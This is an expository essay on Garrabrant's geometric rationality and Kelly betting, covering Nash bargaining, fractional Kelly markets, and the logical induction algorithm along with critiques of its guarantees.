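Garrabrant calls this property compositionality, meaning that you can treat several bettors as one. It holds because a Kelly bettor spends on each outcome in proportion to both their wealth and the probability they assign to that outcome. The group's total spending on each outcome therefore equals what a single Kelly bettor would spend with the group's total wealth and the wealth-weighted average of its members' beliefs.

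People who maximize expected wealth don't combine in this way. Garrabrant would put $100 on heads and Kelly $100 on tails, for a net bet of zero, while Marge would put $200 on tails. Their bets depend only on whether their belief is above or below the price, not on how far it is from the price. Garrabrant compares this to majority rule, where the outcome depends on the district boundaries. Kelly betting resembles proportional representation, where the boundaries don't matter.

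### When the bookmaker takes a cut

So far the odds have been fair. Suppose instead that a winning bet earns only 95 cents per dollar staked. If the two selves of the first example still bet separately, the heads-self wins $57 on its $60 and ends with $117 if the coin lands heads, and the tails-self ends with $78 if it lands tails. They pay the bookmaker to take bets that cancel. Betting less on both sides would save money, but the selves would then have to agree on how to share the saving.

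Garrabrant has the hypotheses use the Nash bargaining solution, which the economist John Nash devised for two parties who could both gain from a deal. Each party has a zero point, and the parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their utilities above those points. If some parties count for more than others, each party's utility above its zero point is raised to the power of its weight. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) recommends this method as the default when utilities can't be compared between people. Measuring one party's utility in different units multiplies the product for every option by the same number, so the choice stays the same.

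He also proves that the solution reconciles two ideas of fairness, because there is always a choice of units in which it has both the highest weighted average utility and the highest minimum utility. For example, the $20 bet at fair odds leaves the heads-self with $120 and the tails-self with $80. If we measure the heads-self's money in units of $120 and the tails-self's in units of $80, each has 1. Moving a dollar from one to the other changes the weighted average by 0.6/120 − 0.4/80 = 0 and lowers the minimum below 1.

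With the bookmaker's cut, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the zero point for each self is having no money. If s is the stake on heads, the selves maximize

(100 + 0.95s)^0.6 × (100 − s)^0.4

The best stake is 17/0.95, or about $17.89. It leaves $117 after heads, the same as before, and about $82.11 after tails instead of $78. The formula is the geometric expectation of wealth, so the bargain must match the Kelly rule for a racetrack that takes a cut.

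### Conditioning without money

Garrabrant has a second route to Bayes' rule that involves no betting. Let P₀ be your old credences over possible worlds, and choose new credences P₁ to maximize the geometric expectation of the credence you give to the true world:

Π P₁(w)^P₀(w)

If you have learned nothing, the best choice is P₁ = P₀, for the same reason that a Kelly bettor spends a(x) = p(x). If you maximized the ordinary expectation instead, you would put all your credence on the most likely world.

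Now suppose you learn that the true world is in some set X. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 post that reconstructs Garrabrant's series, works through the algebra:

1. Setting P₁(X) = 1 at once would give every excluded world a credence of 0. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so no choice would beat any other. Require only that P₁(X) be at least b, a number slightly below 1.
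2. The worlds in X then share a total credence of b. At the best allocation, P₀(w)/P₁(w) is the same for all of them, which gives P₁(w) = b × P₀(w)/P₀(X). The excluded worlds share the remaining 1 − b in the same way.
3. As b approaches 1, the credence in each world in X approaches P₀(w)/P₀(X), and the credence in every other world approaches 0. This is Bayesian conditioning.

For example, suppose three worlds have credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the evidence rules out the first. With b = 0.99, the new credences are 0.01, 0.594 and 0.396. As b approaches 1, they approach 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

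Garrabrant concedes that this is a roundabout way to state a simple rule. It also assumes that changes in credence matter by ratio, so lowering your credence in the true world from 0.11 to 0.01 is much worse than lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8. But it can handle instructions that conditioning can't. If you decide that two events must be independent, the same maximization keeps your old probability for each and removes the correlation between them.

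The method also combines hypotheses into a single forecast. The forecast that maximizes the geometric expectation, averaged over hypotheses by credence, is the ordinary weighted average of their probabilities. This is Marge's 35%, the price that a market of Kelly bettors would set. Garrabrant points out that the maximization still makes sense when some hypotheses assign probabilities only to some questions, although it may then leave other probabilities undetermined.

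### Betting less than the Kelly rule recommends

Many gamblers find the full Kelly stake too risky and bet a fixed fraction of it, such as half. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ is the same as making a full Kelly bet with the belief

λp + (1 − λ)q

where p is your own probability and q is the price. In the 60% example, half Kelly means betting as if heads had a 55% chance. This can be sensible if the price contains information. Someone whose belief rests on 20 observations, and who thinks the market's rests on 80 others, should give their own belief a weight of 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2.

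Garrabrant derives half Kelly from compositionality by treating a bettor as two agents with equal wealth. One makes Kelly bets on the bettor's own view, and the other agrees with the market and so doesn't bet. Together they bet half the Kelly amount.

The difference from Bayesian reasoning appears in the next round. After a win at even odds, the first agent's $50 has become $60 and the second still has $50. A Bayesian would now weight their own view over the market's by 6 to 5 and bet $12. The half-Kelly bettor divides the $110 equally again and bets $11. This moves $5 of the first agent's winnings to the second, so you keep deferring to the market as much as before. Garrabrant finds this reasonable for people who don't fully trust their ability to update. Beygelzimer and colleagues instead propose letting the fraction rise and fall with your record. If you start with equal weights, you can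 then never lose more than half your starting money, because the half that follows the market makes no bets.

Fractional betting changes what a whole market learns. If every bettor uses the same fraction, then after each round

new wealth share = (1 − λ) × old share + λ × Bayesian posterior share

With λ = 0.2, wealth moves only a fifth of the way to where Bayes' rule would put it. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 bettors with this fraction. The price stayed more volatile than the observed frequency of the event. It closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each outcome's weight falls by 4% every round and so halves in about 17 rounds. They chose the 4% by hand to fit the curve. Wealth also remained more evenly spread than a Bayesian posterior, so recent outcomes kept moving the price, whereas in a full-Kelly market wealth concentrates and each new outcome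 moves the price less than the last.

Kets and colleagues found a case in which betting less than the full Kelly amount improves the market's forecast. They simulated two traders who assigned probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to an event whose true probability was 0.6. When both made full Kelly bets, the second trader took all the money and the price went to 0.8. When both staked 1% of the Kelly amount, each kept a share of the money, and the price averaged 0.6 over the last 10,000 of 100,000 rounds.

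The trader who bets on the event makes money on average when the price is below 0.6 and loses money on average when it is above. These transfers of wealth pull the price back toward the true probability of 0.6. This works when stakes are tiny, because wealth then follows average gains. With full Kelly stakes, the swings in wealth are large enough to matter, and the second trader's log wealth grows faster at every price.

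Kets and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that as the stakes shrink toward zero, the average wealth shares in this example approach 0.4 and 0.6, the mixture that prices the event correctly. Betting cautiously helps only when the truth lies between the traders' beliefs, so that every hypothesis is wrong but their errors point in opposite directions. This is the situation in which market selection destroys accuracy. They prove that if both beliefs are too high or both are too low, the trader closer to the truth ends up with all the wealth, however small the bets.

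### Whether ownership justifies the logarithm

Garrabrant's argument doesn't use a logarithm at fair odds, but its premise is very close to its conclusion. The premise that each possible self owns a share equal to its probability, and spends all of it on its own world, already describes the Kelly allocation. Someone who maximizes expected wealth can agree that the tails-self counts for 40% and reply that the expectation already gives it that weight. They disagree with Garrabrant about whether possible selves are like separate people, whom it would be unfair to sacrifice for one another, and probability theory doesn't settle that question.

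Compositionality offers more independent support for the Kelly rule, because most other cautious rules lack it. If Garrabrant, Kelly and Marge all had a relative risk aversion of 2, where a Kelly bettor has 1, Garrabrant and Kelly would together bet about $39.90 on tails, and Marge only about $30.70. Under half Kelly, the pair's combined bet and Marge's bet are both $30 in the first round. In the second round, the pair would bet $13 on tails, while Marge, if she updates by Bayes' rule, would bet about $4.90 on heads. Requiring a group's bets to keep matching a Bayesian's therefore favors full Kelly. This requirement matters more for a group, whose members might gain by merging or splitting up, than for someone betting alone.

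The argument is weaker when the bookmaker takes a cut, because the stake then depends on the choice of zero point. Nash bargaining normally sets each party's zero point at what it would have without a deal. Here, separate bets would give the two selves $117 and $78. Bargaining from those amounts gives a stake of about $20.36 rather than the Kelly stake of $17.89, and leaves both selves better off than separate bets would. Garrabrant gets the Kelly stake by setting both zero points at no money, which makes the bargain equivalent to maximizing expected log wealth.

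The argument also depends on Garrabrant's assumption that each self values money linearly. If each instead has utility equal to the logarithm of one dollar plus its wealth, the stake in the fair-odds example falls from $20 to about $17, and compositionality fails. He is wary of going that far. The long-run argument doesn't depend on the selves' utilities, because it compares only amounts of money.

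StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, proves that anyone who maximizes the geometric expectation of some quantity has the same preferences as someone who maximizes the ordinary expectation of its logarithm. The story about selves therefore gives a new reason for Kelly betting but doesn't change how a Kelly bettor behaves. The equivalence also means that a Kelly bettor obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* contains the related objection that taking the geometric expectation of utility is a confusion, because utility is by definition the thing whose ordinary expectation a consistent person maximizes. That objection doesn't apply to Kelly betting, which takes the geometric expectation of money.

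It does bear on Garrabrant's wider program, which takes the geometric expectation of several people's expected utilities and does produce new behavior. In his example, a married couple would choose Boston, which the husband prefers, over Atlanta, which the wife prefers. If the husband also has a good chance of a job he would love in California, they agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because he has already had his share of the good prospects. This violates the independence axiom, under which a chance of California should not affect the choice between the other two cities. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* finds the couple wise but asks how to formalize their sense of fairness, and how to guarantee that nobody could profit by selling them one change of plan after another. Garrabrant answers that they would stick to the original plan.

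*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* leaves open other questions that bear directly on betting. It doesn't settle why the possible selves should care about representation, meaning how much of the money is bet on their own outcome, rather than money itself. Nor does it settle how to set the fallback for each member of a large group when some members might leave together as a faction. It also leaves open how bargainers should take account of what they could learn from one another, which Nash bargaining ignores.

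The fallbacks can also break compositionality. Suppose two groups have each struck a bargain among their own members, with scores B and C, and now bargain with each other from fallback scores b and c. They will maximize (B − b) × (C − c), whereas a single bargain among all the members would maximize B × C. These generally lead to different choices, but they agree when b and c are both zero, as Garrabrant assumes about money.

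## Logical induction: markets of traders who need not hold complete hypotheses

A Kelly bettor needs a probability for every possible outcome, which is hard to supply when the outcomes are mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. For example, someone who is unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 needs to do a calculation, not make another observation. Probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

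*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to give such claims probabilities while the calculation is still running. The traders can be any reasonably fast programs, including ones that don't assess whether a claim is true. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one use. Some programs cooperate with another program only if they can prove that it will cooperate too, and within a fixed budget they either find the proof or don't. Market prices would give them a probability to use in the meantime.

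### The logical induction criterion

Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and a market maker posts prices for contracts on a finite number of statements. The market maker must buy and sell at those prices, which serve as its probabilities. A trader is a program that, on day n, produces a rule for turning the prices so far into orders. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

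Many contracts never settle, because some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every possible "world". A world is a way of labeling statements true or false that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and is consistent with the theorems proved so far. It may still contain deeper contradictions that the prover hasn't found yet. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, across all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

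For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one contract a day. The trader's possible loss grows until the prover outputs the statement, but every later purchase earns a guaranteed 0.5, so the trader exploits the market. Traders can also profit from statements that are never settled. Suppose a trader spends 5 to buy ten contracts on A at 0.2 and ten on B at 0.3. Once the prover outputs "A or B", the contracts are together worth at least 10 in every remaining world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

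The criterion weakens an older standard of rationality, that nobody should be able to sell you a set of bets that is sure to lose (a Dutch book). Anyone who knows a theorem you don't can construct one, so only someone who knows every theorem meets the old standard. A logical inductor may lose money to a clever trader, but only a limited amount.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion, using an algorithm with four steps:

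1. List every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n, run the program until it finishes or reaches the time limit that the polynomial sets. If it has produced valid orders, use them; otherwise it doesn't trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and trader k joins on day k.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scale down a copy's orders if they could push its losses past its budget in any world still possible. If the original trader's possible losses have ever reached the budget, the copy stops trading.
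3. Add up all the copies' orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink so much faster than the budgets grow that this combined trader can never lose more than 2 in total.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader's orders on day n gain at most 2^(−n) in any world. Its total gain then stays below 1 forever.

Suppose some trader could exploit this market. One of its copies has a budget large enough that it never limits the copy's trades, so that copy exploits the market too. The combined trader gets a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profits and loses at most 2 in total on all the others, so its own profits would be unlimited, which contradicts step 4.

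Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. Consider a rule that raises each contract's price by the number the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Traders' orders must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in prices changes them only slightly, so the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying lists of fractions as prices until one works.

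Continuity also lets the market price statements about itself. Suppose a contract pays 1 if its own price today is below 0.5. If a trader bought below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above, the market would not clear at any price. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price must make no trade at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, so the market can clear there. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such statements approach 0.5.

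### Comparison with a Kelly market

| | Kelly market | Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who trades | Hypotheses with a probability for every outcome of the next observation | Every efficient trading program, joining one per day |
| Stakes | Wealth divided in proportion to the bettor's probabilities | Any continuous function of past and present prices, within a budget |
| Evidence | An observed outcome, which settles that round's contracts | New theorems, which rule out worlds and may settle no contract |
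| Prices | The wealth-weighted average probability | Prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing |
| Guarantee | Total log loss within ln(1/wᵢ) of bettor i's, after any number of rounds | No efficient trader with limited possible losses makes unlimited profits |

The two markets can set the same price. Suppose the first trader on the list orders 0.9 − q contracts at price q, and the second orders 0.3 − q, where a negative order means selling. Their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so their weighted orders cancel at a price of 0.7. Two Kelly bettors who assign probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 would also set a price of 0.7 if the first had twice the second's wealth.

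A Kelly market and the logical induction algorithm differ in what happens once the result is known. If the statement is true, a Kelly market moves wealth from the second trader to the first. In the algorithm, the weights stay at 1/2 and 1/4, and each program can keep placing any orders until its losses use up a budget. Logical inductors do not in general update by Bayes' rule, and their traders need not be Kelly bettors.

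Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and the market would still be a logical inductor, whereas a Bayesian can't recover from a credence of zero. If you divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B and cap the result at 1, these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for a theory that includes B as an axiom. The cap is needed because an early market might price "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. But tomorrow's prices need not equal today's prices conditioned on tomorrow's theorems. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede that how a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

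In the long run the prices become proper probabilities. Each one converges, with the prices of theorems going to 1 and those of statements that the axioms can't settle ending up strictly between 0 and 1.

### A pattern in every second bit

The freedom to bet on only some questions matters most when no hypothesis is right about everything. For example, a sequence of bits might have a 1 in every even position. Hypothesis A assigns probability 100% to each of these 1s, and hypothesis B assigns 50%. On each odd bit, A assigns 90% and B assigns 60% to the same value, which is always wrong.

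| | Probability A gave | Probability B gave |
|---|---|---|
| Each odd bit | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Each even bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each pair of bits | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each pair of bits doubles the odds of B against A. If the two start with equal credence, A's credence falls to about 0.1% after ten pairs. The mixture then gives the next even bit a probability of about 0.5 of being a 1, even though the previous ten even bits were all 1s and A predicted every one of them.

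One repair is to add hypothesis C, which is sure of the even bits and gives each odd bit 50%. C easily beats A and B. But if we also add D, which predicts the odd bits perfectly and gives each even bit 50%, then C and D both give each pair a probability of 0.5, so neither gains a lasting lead. If they start with equal weight, the mixture gives every even bit a 2/3 chance of being a 1, forever. Over the whole sequence the mixture does as well as either hypothesis, which is all the regret bound guarantees. A hypothesis that took its even bits from C and its odd bits from D would beat both, but Bayes' rule doesn't create one.

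If a trader enters B's market with 1% of the wealth, bets everything on 1 before each even bit, and sits out the odd bits, the first even-bit price of a 1 is 0.505. The trader's wealth doubles relative to B's at every even bit. B can't win any of it back on the odd bits, and neither could D, however well D predicts them. After ten even bits, the trader has 91% of the wealth, and the price of a 1 on the next even bit is about 0.96.

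This trader is still a Kelly bettor whose probability for each odd bit equals the market price. It isn't a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense, because it has no probability of its own for those bits. The wealth argument behind the regret bound also applies to it, and shows that the market's total log loss on the even bits exceeds the trader's by at most ln 100, about 4.6. Researchers in online learning call such forecasters sleeping experts.

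Logical induction extends this to any pattern that a fast program can generate. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer and longer to run, and there is no general proof that its outputs are always 0, 1 or 2. For each input n, the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" still has a proof, if only by running the program. On each day n, a trader could buy the claim about input n if its price was below 0.99, then wait for the proof. To avoid unlimited losses to this trader, the market must, from some day on, price each day's claim near 1 that same day, perhaps centuries before the prover gets to it.

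### Partial news and resale

Kelly betting works well even when a theorem reveals only part of the truth, as is usually the case. If prices adjust by conditioning, a bettor who gave the news a probability of 0.8 when the market gave it 0.5 multiplies their wealth by 1.6, just as if they had bet on that news alone. So a Kelly bettor doesn't need to know in advance which questions will be settled. This result assumes that everyone can work out which outcomes the news rules out, which may be the hard part in mathematics.

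Traders can also profit before any news arrives. Suppose Alice buys a contract at 0.3 and later sells it to Bob at 0.45. Her purchase was a prediction that the price would rise, and Bob's purchase is evidence that she was right. Her purchase was also evidence about the prices before it. Some researchers who build on logical induction conclude that every trade is both a prediction and a piece of evidence. On this view, the judge who settles a contract is one more trader, who has unlimited money and offers to buy at 1 or sell at 0. Because the judge never changes position, the judge's trades are purely evidence, and Bayesian updating is the special case in which all evidence comes from such a judge. A trader with less money, or one who pushes a price only as far as 0.6, would supply weaker evidence.

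The proof that a logical inductor's prices converge fits this picture because it relies on resale. If a price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, and would keep the profit whether or not the statement was true. But the criterion still treats the prover's verdicts as final, and it values unsold contracts by what they would pay in the worlds the prover hasn't ruled out, so a high price alone doesn't make their holder richer. The broader view is still informal. For example, it needs a precise account of which traders can safely have unlimited money, since two such traders who disagreed would never settle on a price.

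### Scientific theories as traders

Logical induction has recently attracted interest as a model of science. The law of conservation of energy doesn't determine the half-life of tritium, so it isn't a complete hypothesis, but it could be a trader that bets only on the questions it covers. Many such traders can be right at once, whereas Bayesian hypotheses compete for a total credence of 1.

The model also treats old evidence differently. A Bayesian who thinks of a new hypothesis can score it on past data, but a new trader earns money only from future bets. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists counted this strongly in its favor. A new trader would get no credit for such an explanation. Scientists fall between the two, giving some credit for explaining known facts but more for successful predictions, since a theory's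 inventor may have fitted it to what was already known.

A trader's wealth is a poor measure of how true its theory is. If a trader split its money among ten near-identical copies, each would be just as accurate with a tenth of the wealth. The starting weights in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm are also arbitrary, because the proof works for any ordering of the traders. The algorithm doesn't explain how scientists come up with good theories, since it tries every program in turn.

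### How much the guarantee is worth

The criterion constrains prices only in the long run, so a logical inductor could set arbitrary prices for its first billion days. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for its prices to become reliable. Suppose you could calculate, for any provable statement and any level below 1, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level. The price of a statement without a proof settles below 1, so for some level it would eventually be too low after the calculated day. You could then find out whether any statement has a proof by waiting for either a proof or a price that is too low, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

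Critics add that the guarantee depends on traders who haven't joined yet. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after some astronomically large number, every price anyone could live to see would be the same, but the guarantee would no longer hold. If an eventual guarantee were enough, trying every fraction in an arbitrary order would count as a way to solve equations, because it eventually comes as close to the answer as you like.

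Defenders reply that Bayesian learning has a similar weakness. No method can distinguish two hypotheses before their predictions differ, and a hypothesis with a tiny prior takes a long time to win. They add that the algorithm does better than the criterion requires. The combined trader gains at most 1 overall and loses at most 2 on any group of copies, so if trader k's possible losses stay below b, it can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b).

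This limit holds on every day, as the regret bound for Kelly bettors does, but it is much looser. Suppose the tenth trader on the list risks less than 1, buying single contracts at 0.9 or less on statements that all turn out to be provable. The limit allows about 61,000 such purchases. A Kelly bettor who was sure of the same statements and started with a wealth share of 2^(−10) could make at most 65, because its wealth would grow by at least a ninth each time and can't exceed the market's total wealth. For the thousandth trader, the algorithm's limit has more than 300 digits. The defenders are right that some delay is unavoidable, but the critics' practical point still holds because the delay can be this long.

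The running time is just as bad, because the number of worlds to check can double with each new statement and the algorithm searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and note that the algorithm can't focus on a chosen question. They hope for practical descendants that use fast traders and approximate prices in a narrow field. In related work, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trains language models against a bettor that learns to exploit inconsistent probabilities. It borrows the idea of bettors with limited abilities but doesn't use the 2016 algorithm.

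Another criticism is that much of this already existed in online learning. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes the resemblance and describes a logical inductor as giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. Garrabrant and colleagues present their work as an extension of Beygelzimer and colleagues' betting markets to every statement in a formal language. An earlier method called defensive forecasting had also used continuity to find forecasts that a betting strategy can't beat. Logical induction mainly adds a broader idea of an expert. In standard methods each expert makes forecasts, whereas a trader here can simply buy whichever of "A" and "not not A" is cheaper and sell the other, whatever A means.

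Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that the framework makes no use of the structure of statements about "some" or "all" numbers. A rule can be verified in case after case without a logical inductor's price for "this holds for all numbers" ever approaching 1. This is partly unavoidable, because no computable method can always become certain of true general rules in this way and also be fully consistent in the limit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead propose a contract on "some number has this property" that the holder may exchange for one that pays if any number on a finite list of the holder's choosing has the property.

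They also object that a logical inductor takes its axioms as given. They would prefer a market in which people trust a set of axioms because it has made money.
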